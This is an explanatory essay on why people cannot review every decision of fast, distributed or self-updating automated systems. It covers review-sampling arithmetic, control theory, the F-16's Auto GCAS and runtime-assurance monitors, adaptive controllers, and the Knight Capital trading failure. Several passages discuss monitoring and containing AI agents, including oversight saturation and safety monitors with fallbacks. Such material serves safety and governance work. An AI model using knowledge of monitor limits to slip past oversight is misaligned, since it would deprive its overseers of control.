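# Human oversight of fast, distributed and self-updating automated decision systems

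## Why people cannot check every decision of a fast system

An automated decision system is software that decides and acts, or triggers an action, without a person deciding each case. Such systems trade shares, block hostile web traffic, adjust the dose of an insulin pump and choose which advertisement a reader sees. Human oversight is the work people do to limit the risks of such a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Company policies and statutes, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, rely heavily on human oversight.

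The definition assumes a person who has time to step in, can see what the system is doing and understands how it works. With some systems, none of these conditions holds.

A fast system can cause harm before a person has time to understand the situation and react, a mismatch that Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. One of their examples is fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise as it happens.

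When a system is distributed, meaning that it runs in many places at once, a person at one screen sees only part of it and may miss faults that appear only in the combined results. For example, a hiring program can give each applicant a plausible score and still rank one group too low on average. Gaube and colleagues note that warning signals may emerge only in aggregate or be scattered across components.

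A self-updating system changes its model, data or settings during use without a person making each change, so what an overseer learned about it in March may be false in April. Manheim and Homewood recall an old result of control theory that a person can control a system only if they know it and receive sufficient feedback from it. Feedback that comes late also causes problems.

### The arithmetic of review

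Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a second, or 86.4 million a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 120 an hour, or 960 in eight hours without a break. Checking every decision would therefore take 90,000 reviewers a day, seven days a week. Cutting the time per decision to 15 seconds would still require 45,000 reviewers.

The usual retreat is to a random sample. One reviewer covers one decision in 90,000. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the system makes 8,640 errors a day and the reviewer finds one about every ten days, supposing that she recognises it when she sees it. How much a sample is worth depends on how common the fault is:

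| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors a day | What a random sample of 960 a day finds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4,320,000 | 48 a day |
| 1 in 100 | 864,000 | about 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86,400 | about 1 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,640 | 1 in about 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 86 | 1 in almost 3 years |

Sampling works well for common faults. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a single day's sample will usually give an estimate between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, and a jump to 10 per cent would show up the same day. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the 86.4 million decisions it is drawn from.

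A daily sample can miss rare faults. If the reviewer finds no errors in a day, that rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above roughly 0.3 per cent, and a rate just below that still means about 270,000 errors a day. The sample can also miss short bursts of errors. If the system got every decision wrong for one minute, it would make 60,000 errors, and the chance of the day's sample including any of them would be slightly less than half. Pooling samples from many days helps only if the system stayed the same throughout, which a self-updating system does not.

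Operators can also select cases for review instead of drawing them at random. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists preselecting outputs among the design features that can help a supervisor. It describes a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a fixed probability. If the set holds one answer, the decision goes through automatically; if it holds several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this makes the person and machine together more accurate. Selection also reduces the workload. A filter that forwards one decision in 1,000 produces 86,400 cases a day, which is work for 90 reviewers.

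But the filter determines which mistakes people see, and nobody sees an error that it rates as safe. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI in public services, similarly argues from an experiment in routing outputs to reviewers that oversight depends partly on what reaches them, however competent they are. The experiment was small, with one task and one model, and did not observe what reviewers decided.

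Adding reviewers does not solve this for long where output is easy to expand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of decisions persistently exceeds what reviewers can check, given that review capacity grows slowly and that the reviewers or the organisation deploying the system are blamed for missed errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and adds that the load compounds with the number of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Saturation can set in long before any visible failure, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that review is working.

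### Where the person stands, and when

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common definitions of three kinds of human involvement, named by their position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

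The spatial terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are loose, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it runs by default but she can stop or change it. Requiring her approval before an action therefore puts her in the loop, while allowing her a few seconds to veto it puts her on the loop, although the two may look alike on a screen. A person who approves everything unread is still in the loop, so her presence there is little evidence of supervision.

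A gate with one reviewer would limit the system above to 960 decisions a day, removing the speed it was built for. A switch keeps the speed but works only if the person notices the problem in time.

Human oversight can also be sorted by when people act: ex ante (before the system acts), in-flight (while it acts) or ex post (afterwards). When a system is too fast to interrupt, people mostly cannot act in-flight, at least on single decisions. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car's emergency brake. No person can correct the decision to brake as it happens, but someone can set the brake's sensitivity beforehand, inspect how it behaves on the road and adjust the setting. Baum and Laux call this the anticipatory mode. Ex post review can change only the decisions that come after the one reviewed. An advantage of an ex ante limit is that the machine applies it to every decision, even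 though no person looks at any of them.

Manheim and Homewood divide the field differently, by function. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, taken before or during operation. Oversight detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid future ones, and it happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. Confining a program to a sandbox is therefore control, while auditing its logs and imposing liability for damage are oversight. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as deliberately attacking a system before release to find its weak points, but a control is still needed to fix what the testers find. Laws and much of the literature call both functions "oversight", so a limit fixed in advance is oversight in that wider sense but control in Manheim and Homewood's.

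Ex post remedies suit harms that are practical to undo, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but they do little when someone has died. Ex ante control does not depend on human reaction time, but its designers must describe in advance every situation in which the limits have to hold. Engineers can do that for a fuel pump, but where the context shifts or the range of possible actions is open, they will leave specification gaps, which are situations that the rules omit or describe wrongly.

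A workable combination may not exist. Manheim and Homewood warn that no existing method suffices for some systems, and they say the developer or deployer must show which risk each method addresses and why it is enough. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but sceptical about systems with risks that nobody has yet identified. As a rough measure, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. For the lone reviewer above, coverage is about 0.001 per cent, so the product would be no higher than that even if detection and remediation were perfect.

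### What an effective supervisor needs

A person may hold the right position in the loop and still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button on a factory robot provides it, while a broken stop button is a "pseudo-option". She needs epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of the system's state, the risk and the action that would avert it. She also needs self-control, so that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy self-control, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk. A manager who must both invite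 the strongest candidates and check the ranking for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. A supervisor who has to file a report after every override may decide to let a doubtful output stand.

On their account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If a supervisor has only a fraction of a second to veto a decision, or her screen does not show what she needs to know, she is not morally responsible for the harm, whatever her job description says. The company that deployed the system may be, if it had the power, knowledge and freedom to arrange things otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers who lack the means to prevent a failure can become scapegoats for it.

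The conditions can be used to test a particular system by checking which of them fails. Speed mostly reduces the overseer's causal power, while distribution and self-updating limit epistemic access. The test is better at identifying missing conditions than at certifying that oversight is effective. The paper that sets out the conditions treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately does not specify how much is "sufficient" in a given setting.

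### Attention and skill

Real reviewers, unlike the ideal one assumed so far, miss some of the errors put in front of them, partly for good reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. If a reviewer saw 960 decisions a day, of which one in 10,000 was wrong, she could approve them all unread and be mistaken only about once in ten days. As Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to divert attention from a reliable system, and when nothing bad happens for some time, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

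Most of the evidence comes from settings slower than those discussed here. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, with error rates of around 55 per cent, even though they had the information needed to catch the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. If people defer to a machine in these settings, they are unlikely to judge more independently when making a stream of 30-second checks.

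Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did catch automated errors, and research in which people trained on faulty outputs got better at spotting such faults later. Having reviewers think about a case before they decide also seems to counter part of the effect, but it takes longer. At 60 seconds a decision, the system would need 180,000 reviewers instead of 90,000.

People who only monitor a system also struggle to stay vigilant over long periods, which Gaube and colleagues count among the well-documented obstacles to oversight. People who must approve decisions face decision fatigue instead, and after repeated requests they begin to respond by reflex.

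The classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is older than any of these systems. This short paper on industrial process control argued that automation may worsen the problems with human operators that it is meant to remove. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the process and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, and both decay without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Automation therefore takes away the practice that operators need for an emergency. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) adds that a person needs time to move from monitoring to controlling.

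The operator of a slower system can at least take over by hand, but nobody can make 1,000 decisions a second. For fast systems, the skill worth preserving is therefore diagnosis, which means seeing that something is wrong, finding out what, and knowing which part to stop. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots fly without autopilot. This can maintain a person's judgement of single cases, but it gives them no experience of how millions of cases behave together.

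### Recognising when oversight is infeasible

Gaube and colleagues respond to these limits by dividing oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers and senior staff watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. This division suits fast systems better than a lone reviewer does, because people in the systemic layer never need to see every decision.

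The framework also calls for identifying and reporting conditions in which human intervention is infeasible. Feasibility depends partly on how often intervention is needed, how much effort it takes and how urgent it is. In the framework's air traffic control example, organisations discover infeasible conditions through workload studies, analysis of the mental tasks involved and incident investigations. They report these conditions to controllers and ground staff, who restrict operations, to developers, who redesign the software or its interface, and to regulators, who may change certification requirements. Many organisations also keep a basic backup that does just enough to land all aircraft safely if the main systems become unusable.

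Air traffic control is a favourable case for human oversight because highly trained people handle a limited number of aircraft and have a tested fallback. The authors say infeasible oversight is almost unheard of there. Their other worked examples are hiring, insulin delivery and radiology. In all four, they filled in a template to see whether it was practical, but did not measure whether it reduced harm. They give no threshold at which oversight counts as infeasible, and they list what should follow when meaningful oversight cannot be achieved as an open question. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that such systems might need containment, with guardrails that people put in place before deployment.

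## What control theory says, and a flight system that applies it

Setting limits before a machine runs is ordinary practice in control engineering, which studies how to hold a changing system near a desired state. Its basic device is the feedback loop, in which a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator reduces the difference. Then the cycle repeats. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is at 18 and off when it reaches 20. The resident chooses the target and can change it, but does not approve each switch.

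The resident and the thermostat form two nested loops. The inner loop works the boiler every few minutes. The outer loop runs over days, as the resident notices that her evenings are cold or her bills high and moves the dial. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied this arrangement as supervisory control. In his definition, a computer closes a control loop by itself, while one or more people program it from time to time and continually receive information from it. He divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning what the machine is to do, teaching it the plan by programming it, monitoring it, intervening if something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. Planning and teaching are ex ante, monitoring and intervening are in-flight, and learning is ex post. A person who is too slow to monitor and intervene can still plan, teach and learn.

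Supervisory control suits work at a distance for the same reason. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a driver on Earth who steers a lunar rover by joystick sees every obstacle late. If the rover avoids rocks by itself and the driver only chooses the destination, instructions still arrive late, but the delay does not make the steering unstable.

### The cost of delay

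Delay does most damage when an error feeds on itself. Let x be the size of an error that grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = ax and the error doubles every 0.69/a seconds. An overseer pushes back in proportion to the error she sees, but what she sees is τ seconds old. With k as the strength of her correction, the error follows

dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − τ).

If k is smaller than a, the error keeps growing. If k is too large, she keeps correcting an error that has already gone, drives the system past its target and then overcorrects the other way, with wider swings each time. A longer delay narrows the range of k that works, and once aτ reaches 1, no value of k does.

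Suppose that a person needs ten seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act. The table shows how much room she has.

| Time in which the error doubles | aτ | Correction strengths that work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.12 | from a to about 13a |
| 13.9 seconds | 0.50 | from a to about 2.5a |
| 7.7 seconds | 0.90 | from a to about 1.17a |
| less than 6.9 seconds | above 1 | none |

The bound applies when an overseer corrects in proportion to an old observation. An overseer with a good model of the system can do better by using it to estimate the current error and correcting for that. But she cannot use the model to predict an unexpected disturbance. If errors double every second and a disturbance arrives just after she looks, it will be 1,024 times larger by the time her response takes effect ten seconds later.

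An overseer who takes ten seconds to respond will struggle when one wrong action causes the next. Many errors do not compound in this way. A filter that wrongly blocks 50 customers an hour does harm in proportion to the delay, and a person who arrives an hour late can still correct it.

Trying harder does not remove this limit. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies classical control ideas to AI agents, makes the same point about information, arguing that a regulator will fail if it cannot obtain and send corrections fast enough, even if its strategy is sound and its actuators are strong.

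### What an overseer can see and change

Besides speed, an overseer needs a system that is observable and controllable. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs, and controllable if the available inputs can move it from any state to any other. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies both terms to AI agents. If the monitoring does not cover the part of an agent's state that is drifting, nobody can detect the drift. The available interventions, such as revising the prompt, withdrawing a tool or ending the run, must also be able to return the agent to safe operation from any state it can reach. These conditions closely match the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of a human supervisor.

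A large log does not guarantee observability. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers a record that lists each action, its time and whether the rules permitted it. Such a record does not show whether a person could have intervened, because that depends on who had the authority and how much time they had.

The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) adds a condition about the number of responses a regulator has. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes its central line: "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D the disturbance. Variety means the number of distinguishable states, usually expressed as a logarithm. In the notation of *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, the variety left in the outcome is at least V(E) − V(R), the variety of the environment minus that of the regulator.

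If 16 disturbances can hit a system, each needing a different response, and the regulator has four responses, the variety left over is at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits. At least four different outcomes therefore remain possible, however well the regulator chooses.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains the law with a heating system that is too weak for a blizzard. Heating that is strong enough but responds too late lacks what the paper calls temporal variety. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. Only the second counts towards the law, so a stop button that no employee dares to press adds nothing. Ashby also found that a regulator's performance is limited by the capacity of the channel through which it receives information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* applies this limit to an evaluator that reports each result as a score from 1 to 5. Each score carries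 at most 2.32 bits, however complicated the thing it describes.

### Does the law rule out periodic audits?

Janssen applies the law to AI agents that choose their own course of action. He writes that a point-in-time audit, as the only form of oversight for a fleet of these agents, is "in the wrong class" because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. He calls this an application of the law, not a proof, and grades it in his list of claims as defensible but contestable. Telukunta and colleagues cite the argument without that reservation and make the stronger claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

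The paper's mathematics does not establish this. The paper first requires that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty that remains about that behaviour once the state of the oversight system is known. But the right-hand side is the information that the oversight system and the agents' behaviour share, which can never exceed H(O), so the inequality holds for every overseer, even one who is not watching the agents. A second condition multiplies human variety by the gain from tools such as automated triage and requires the product to match the variety of the agents. An organisation can fail this condition, but testing it would require measuring people, tools and agents in the same units.

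Under Ashby's law, disturbances also count as different only if they require different responses. A thermostat can handle many kinds of weather with only two states because every cold spell requires the same action. An auditor who can only withdraw a system may likewise have all the variety she needs, if withdrawal is the right response to every serious fault and she can act in time to prevent the harm.

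Harm often has to be stopped quickly, and in those cases delay is the better argument against relying on periodic audits alone. A quarterly audit can begin three months after the harm occurs, and writing it up takes longer still. That delay may be tolerable if the quality of translations is declining gradually, but not if an agent is sending money to strangers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that where agents take irreversible actions, such as financial transactions or changes to a live database, retrospective oversight alone is insufficient if it leaves an unacceptable risk. Speed and irreversibility therefore rule out periodic audit as the sole safeguard in the many cases where they apply, although the law of requisite variety does not do so by itself.

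### A system that takes the controls at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may have passed out from high g-forces, lost track of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of deaths in the F-16. The laboratory claims that its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

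Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help a pilot who is unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) argued that any further large reduction in accidents would need a system that also takes control and flies the aircraft out of danger.

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the flight path. According to Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at a nominal 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and then hands control back to the pilot.

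A simple calculation shows how little time there is. Suppose that the aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second and that the recovery gives it a net upward acceleration of 4 g, which is the 5 g pull less 1 g for gravity. Ignoring the roll and the changing direction of lift, the height it loses is

v²/2a = 150² / (2 × 39.2) ≈ 287 metres,

and the descent stops after 3.8 seconds. Every second of reaction time adds 150 metres. A person who needed ten seconds would have to begin at about 1,790 metres, and a warning set that high would go off on many ordinary low-level flights.

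A reported dive by an F-22, another fighter with a version of the system, roughly fits this estimate. According to EurAsian Times, the software took control at 4,520 feet above the water, when the aircraft was flying at 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the surface, so it lost about 850 metres. The formula gives 730 metres for the same descent at 4 g, and the remaining 120 metres equal half a second of descent at the initial rate.

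### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They chose this order because a safety system that causes crashes is worse than none, and pilots will switch off one that keeps interrupting them. Pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that are prone to false alarms, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on fitting the system to light aircraft.

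The system triggers late because of the second requirement. It has to wait until any competent pilot would already have acted. Aviation Today (2018) describes this as the point past which a pilot could no longer react, and quotes a figure of 1.5 seconds from a test pilot who worked on the system. By then there is no time to ask anyone for approval.

Engineers therefore chose in advance the terrain data, the model of the aircraft, the strength of the pull-up and the safety margin, and then tested whether the system interfered with normal flying. In 1998, a test team flew more than 350 manoeuvres over 29 flights, partly to find out where the system might hinder standard tactical missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a later campaign of 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

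Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect for the civil version too, so that a pilot can take over at once after a false activation. A conscious pilot is therefore on the loop, but the system does not depend on the pilot being conscious.

Their civil design also limits the safety system itself. Auto GCAS sends its commands to a certified autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates, whatever the command. A single fault in Auto GCAS would therefore produce a wrong but moderate manoeuvre, whereas a fault in the autopilot's own motors could push the controls to the limit of their travel. Even so, the report warns that a single fault could become catastrophic without alerts and a timely response from the pilot. It asks regulators to weigh the small chance that the system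 causes an accident against the deaths it would prevent.

### The record, the misses and the pilots' trust

*Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes the same totals to the head of the company's Israeli branch.

Deciding which recoveries count as saves is partly a matter of judgement. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three F-22 recoveries, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. EurAsian Times attributes the difference to changes in the available data and differences between software versions. The Safety Center told Popular Science that two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada regained it during the automatic pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The software had engaged at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000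 feet in the other.

A list of saves also can't confirm the claim of 98 per cent, because it doesn't show how many aircraft crashed into the ground despite having a working system. The list is good evidence that the system has saved lives, but weak evidence of how often it fails.

Some of the accidents that the ground collision avoidance system did not prevent involved aircraft that lacked it. About two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system when Popular Science published *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Taiwan was still waiting for a version compatible with its F-16Vs' older, analogue flight controls when it lost one of the jets at sea in January 2026. Another Taiwanese pilot had lost consciousness a month earlier and fallen from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*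 (2026). A former instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, which could not have worked if the aircraft's mission computer had failed.

Navigation data are a similar weak point. In December 2023 an American F-16C crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports findings about the instruments, not Auto GCAS. But a system that locates the ground by comparing a GPS position with a map cannot reliably do so when the position is wrong or missing, which is also when a pilot in cloud most needs help.

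The developers expected fighter pilots to resist the system. Mark Skoog of NASA recalled in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that pilots accepted the argument for it once they saw how late it acts. They told him that if they had only split seconds left, they had obviously misunderstood the situation: "Take me out of the loop." He found senior people on the ground harder to convince. This is one developer's recollection, but Ho and colleagues (2017) studied the question systematically in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Their semi-structured interviews with operational F-16 pilots found that the pilots generally trusted the system. Its reliability and known saves strengthened that trust, though many pilots kept a healthy scepticism. The interviews also suggested that a display cue showing an approaching activation might change how pilots fly.

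In September 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to cross a safety bound. In the F-16, the complex controller is the pilot. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice for this design. LeClair and colleagues tested a light-aircraft version that follows it, built on NASA software. In 53 flights the aircraft avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents. The testers also found critical deficiencies in the software, so the monitor needs as much scrutiny as the controller.

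*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes an influential design called the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simple and thoroughly verified one stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. Engineers first calculate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety, and the module switches to that controller before the system leaves the region. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The safety argument covers the simple controller and the switch, so it still holds if the complex controller is faulty or has been replaced.

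Control barrier functions replace the sudden switch with a graded correction. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the boundary, and requires that dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it can approach it. At each instant, a filter selects the action closest to the main controller's request that meets this requirement.

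For the descending aircraft, let z be its height, v its rate of descent and A the greatest net upward acceleration available. Then h = z − v²/2A is the height to spare after a full pull-up, and the rule requires an upward acceleration of at least A(1 − αh/v). With v at 150 metres per second and α at 1 per second, the aircraft may not speed up its descent once the height to spare falls to 150 metres. At 75 metres it must use at least half of the full pull-up, and at zero all of it. If α is 5, the rule does not affect an aircraft in steady descent until the height to spare falls to 30 metres, and the correction then comes on abruptly.

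Choosing α involves the same trade-off between the pilot's freedom and a gentle recovery. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) applies the method to the same problem as Auto GCAS, to avoid unnecessary activations.

Because the monitor checks only actions, not the reasoning behind them, it suits learned controllers, whose workings are hard to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor, derived from a formal specification, that sits between a learning program and its environment and corrects unsafe actions while the program is still learning. Telukunta and colleagues describe recent designs for industrial plants in which a language model's proposed actions go through simulation and validation. If the model uses up its allowed attempts, control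 passes to a conservative fallback or a human operator.

All these designs need a model that predicts the system well enough, a bound that the monitor can measure, and a safe fallback. Auto GCAS has a flight model and a terrain map, measures its bound in metres, and can pull up. These requirements are harder to meet in other fields. No instrument measures fairness the way an altimeter measures height, and proposals to give AI agents norms in advance face the same problem. A stock exchange can pause trading, but many systems have no safe fallback.

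An aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground can hit another aircraft. The Air Force therefore developed a second system to prevent collisions in the air, and Air Combat Command describes work to combine the two systems. Each limit may be sound by itself, but someone still has to decide in advance what happens when they conflict.

### Controllers that retune themselves

The monitors described so far keep the settings their designers gave them, but an adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, usually because the thing it controls changes too. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew from dense air to the edge of space, where moving its control surfaces had far less effect. The third X-15 therefore carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gain (the strength of its corrections). The MH-96 raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then kept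 the gain near that level.

On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the aircraft's controls during a flight by Michael Adams. He probably misread an instrument, and the aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin at about Mach 5. It came out of the spin in an inverted dive from which he might still have recovered. The adaptive controller had not started the emergency, but it prevented recovery because its gain was too high for the thickening air and it did not reduce the gain in time. The aircraft pitched up and down with increasing violence until loads passed 15 g and it broke up, killing Adams.

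In the following years theorists designed adaptive controllers with mathematical proofs of stability. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, 1985) showed that a small effect missing from the designer's model could make such controllers unstable. Its example was a simple process, 2/(s + 1) in the notation of control theory, with a small added effect about 15 times faster than the process itself. A designer could easily overlook such an effect.

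Proportional feedback is stable at any positive gain in the simplified model, but it becomes unstable at a gain of about 17 when the fast effect is included. In the simulations, a persistent disturbance or a command signal that oscillated at the wrong frequency kept the error from vanishing, so the controller went on adjusting. Its gains drifted upwards until the system became unstable, sometimes after seeming to work well for a long time. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the structure of the process, which was not the case here.

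Engineers responded by restricting the adaptation. A dead zone stops it when the error is small enough to be noise. Leakage slowly pulls the settings back towards values chosen beforehand, so that they cannot drift indefinitely. Projection sets a hard limit on how far the controller can change by keeping the controller's settings within a fixed range. Designers also slow the adaptation, or ensure that the incoming signals are varied enough to learn from.

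These methods made adaptive control much more robust. People must still decide which settings the machine may never reach, but they can do so in advance and at their own speed. To decide, they must know which settings are dangerous. In Rohrs and colleagues' example, a designer who trusted the simplified model would have seen no reason to cap the gain.

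## Stock trading: limits at the firm's gate and pauses for the whole market

Limits fixed in advance suit stock trading because computers can already measure most of what matters: the price and size of each order, the number of orders and the money a firm has at stake. Regulators require brokers to check their orders against such limits before the orders leave the firm, and exchanges to pause trading when prices move too far too quickly. The checks are meant to contain a firm's own mistakes, while the pauses deal with problems that arise as firms trade with one another.

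### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about ten per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the router's failure in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

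Knight wrote router code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight's programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server without it.

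Power Peg also no longer stopped when a parent order was complete. It used to stop by counting the shares traded for each order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. A staged rollout can expose such a mistake, but the orders that would have exposed this one did not arrive until 1 August, when the programme opened.

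From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

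Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account when the market opened. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

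One of their attempts made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The fault was that one server had never received the new code, so undoing the latest change, a sensible first response to many software failures, was the wrong fix here. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, even if nobody understood the cause.

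### The Market Access Rule

A rule against this kind of failure was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. The broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or if its price, size or repetition suggests an error. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so that customers cannot loosen them.

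The SEC found that Knight fell short on almost every part of the rule:

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic refusal of orders beyond a capital threshold for the whole firm | Position limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide threshold that could stop orders |
| Automatic refusal of erroneous or duplicate orders, singly or over a short period | Checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check on what came out |
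| Procedures for the other risks of market access | No written procedure for installing router code and no guidance on disconnecting a faulty system |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Regular review of whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a malfunction of the router |
| Yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

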